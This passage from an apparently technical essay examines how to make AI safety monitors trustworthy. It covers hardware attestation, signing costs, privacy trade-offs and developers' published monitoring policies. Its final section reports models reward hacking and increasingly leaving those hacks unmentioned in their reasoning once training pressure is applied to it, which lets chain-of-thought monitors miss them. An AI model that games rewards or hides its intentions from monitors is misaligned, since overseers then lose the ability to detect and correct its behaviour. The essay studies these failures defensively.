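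The number of agents also affects how long signing takes. OpenAI has used 10,000 agents together on a single mathematics problem, according to 日本時事新聞. If each sent one request to a monitor at the same moment, a single enclave making KNOX's signatures would need about one second to sign all the verdicts. Producing a separate hardware report for each verdict, at about 4 milliseconds per report, would take 40 seconds, so at this scale the enclave has to sign with its own key.

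The amount of extra computing required depends mainly on which machines the company protects. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead. At that rate, a monitor would use 20 units of computing for every 100 used by the monitored models. If confidential mode reduces capacity by 15%, as Wang and colleagues measured for one model, protecting only the monitor would require about 3.5 extra units (20 / 0.85 − 20), and protecting the models too would require about 21 (120 / 0.85 − 120).

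A company on a limited budget might therefore start with the monitor. An auditor could then confirm which monitor ran and what it decided, but not that the transcripts it received were genuine.

### Secrecy for users and visibility for monitors

Customers of private inference want proof that nobody can read their conversations later, but an auditor may need to read them months afterwards. Automated review that hides conversations from the provider's staff, as in OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, partly resolves this conflict.

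This arrangement works for misuse that is visible in one conversation. But 日本時事新聞 reports that after releasing a model, OpenAI also relies on investigations that combine information from several accounts to find people who use its models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. An enclave that keeps no record of each conversation provides little information for such investigations. If it sends out more, customers have less privacy. Attestation can at least make this choice visible if the rules for what leaves the enclave are part of the measured software, because the company then can't loosen them without changing the measurement.

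The conflict is milder when a company monitors its own agents. The software company can already read its own repositories, so it doesn't have to hide the coding agent's transcripts from itself. It still has to protect any customer records in them, for example by restricting who can open the log. Internal agents are therefore probably the best place to start, especially since they often have access to the systems a company most needs to protect.

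### What developers and public bodies have published

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. 日本時事新聞's account describes four protections: training the model to behave as intended, isolating it, blocking dangerous requests or actions, and monitoring. OpenAI now monitors almost all uses of its frontier models inside and outside the company, including every internal use that involves tools. Employees who use its coding agent, Codex, generally have to turn on Auto-Review, which assesses potentially risky actions and refers them back to the user.

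Some of these measures divide responsibility in the way described above. The halt mechanism is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works whether or not a researcher's program includes a way to stop. An internal safety group can review decisions at each stage, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the process. Any employee can nominate an incident for public disclosure, and if people disagree about publishing it, the safety group decides.

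These measures mostly concern whether monitoring happens and how quickly people can act on it. The account of the three stages mentions no signatures, attestation or tamper-evident logs for the material that monitors read. OpenAI may use them without saying so, since companies often keep such details private.

OpenAI's description of its monitoring system covers tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits of internal traffic, and red-teaming, in which testers try to defeat the system. Tests on recorded incidents can measure how often a monitor recognises bad behaviour, but they provide less evidence about the security of the live channel, because the testers choose the records and already know they are genuine.

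Safety documentation could fill this gap. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. It treats full safety cases, which are comprehensive arguments backed by evidence, as a goal to work towards. A safety case that relies on a monitor should also give reasons to believe that the monitor's inputs are genuine.

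#### RAND's guidance

RAND's page on confidential computing is a general introduction and doesn't cover the messages that a safety monitor receives. It lists products from AMD, Intel, IBM, Arm and the large cloud companies, and includes a warning against using the tool AICert in production because it was still under development in August 2025. It also defines attestation more broadly than chipmakers do, as technical assurance of properties such as a model's performance, fairness or robustness. Under that definition, a signed safety score counts as attestation, but a company could also use the word for a document not backed by hardware proof.

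The page repeats a claim by Vaultody, a company that looks after digital assets, that hardware enclaves are "tamper-proof against physical access". TEE.fail and DDRop have since shown that this is untrue of current Intel and AMD servers. A reader who relied on the claim might accept an attestation report from a machine in the physical possession of the company under review.

RAND's separate work on protecting model weights is stricter. Pattern Labs and Anthropic explain that it defines five security levels, with the top two for models whose theft would be especially dangerous. At these levels, RAND calls for a TEE that resists physical attacks, keys that the TEE generates and keeps, and code that reviewers have specified in advance, audited and signed. At the highest level, it also recommends a team to look for unknown flaws in the systems protecting the weights.

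These recommendations are meant to prevent theft, but they would suit a recorder or a monitor equally well. Resistance to physical attack, which AMD and Intel don't promise, is probably the hardest to meet.

### Genuine records of dishonest reasoning

Even perfect protection for the channel guarantees only that the monitor receives what the model wrote. OpenAI's defences now depend more on that text. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August 2026, lists expanded monitoring of models' reasoning among the company's new safeguards.

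There is good evidence that reading a model's reasoning helps. An OpenAI paper from March 2025, *CoT Monitoring*, describes using GPT-4o, an ordinary language model, to check another model's reasoning for *reward hacking*, which means earning a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. GPT-4o was very effective at this because the other model often wrote out its intentions. But the researchers left open whether such reasoning is complete, and a model can learn to leave things out.

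Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), analyses a small training run that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. During training, signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions became 26% more common, while words related to hacking became 61% less common. The share of hacks that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

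Suppose a batch of solutions at the start of training contained 100 hacks. About 11 of them would have been silent. If actual hacks increased as much as the signs of them did, a batch of the same size at the end would have contained 126, about 46 of them silent. A monitor that relied entirely on the model's admissions would have missed about four times as many hacks at the end of training as at the start.

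Nobody forged anything in this example, so signatures, logs, attestation and recomputation would all have confirmed that the transcripts were genuine.

The run was small and wasn't part of any production model, so the percentages may not apply to Gemini. But Google also examined a comparable run in which the model's reasoning wasn't visible, and the model mentioned hacking about as often throughout that run. This makes it much more likely that the pressure on the reasoning caused the change.

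The same kind of pressure can arise by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* notes that Anthropic reported exposing about 8% of Claude Mythos's reasoning to the reward function, the program that scores a model's attempts in training. The same technical error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 and went unnoticed for a long time. An earlier error had affected far fewer training episodes for Opus 4.6.

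The exposure doesn't prove that these models learned to hide anything, but it means that a monitor's operator needs to know how a company trained the model, as well as whether its transcripts are genuine. A reliable training log could help by showing what the reward function read and which model versions the error affected.

A monitor is less exposed to this problem if it also checks what the model did. Google could count the silent hacks because it examined the solutions as well as the reasoning. In the coding agent's case, the monitor would check the agent's claims about "archive" against the engineer's note and the files in the folder. Training the agent to keep quiet wouldn't change the note or the files.
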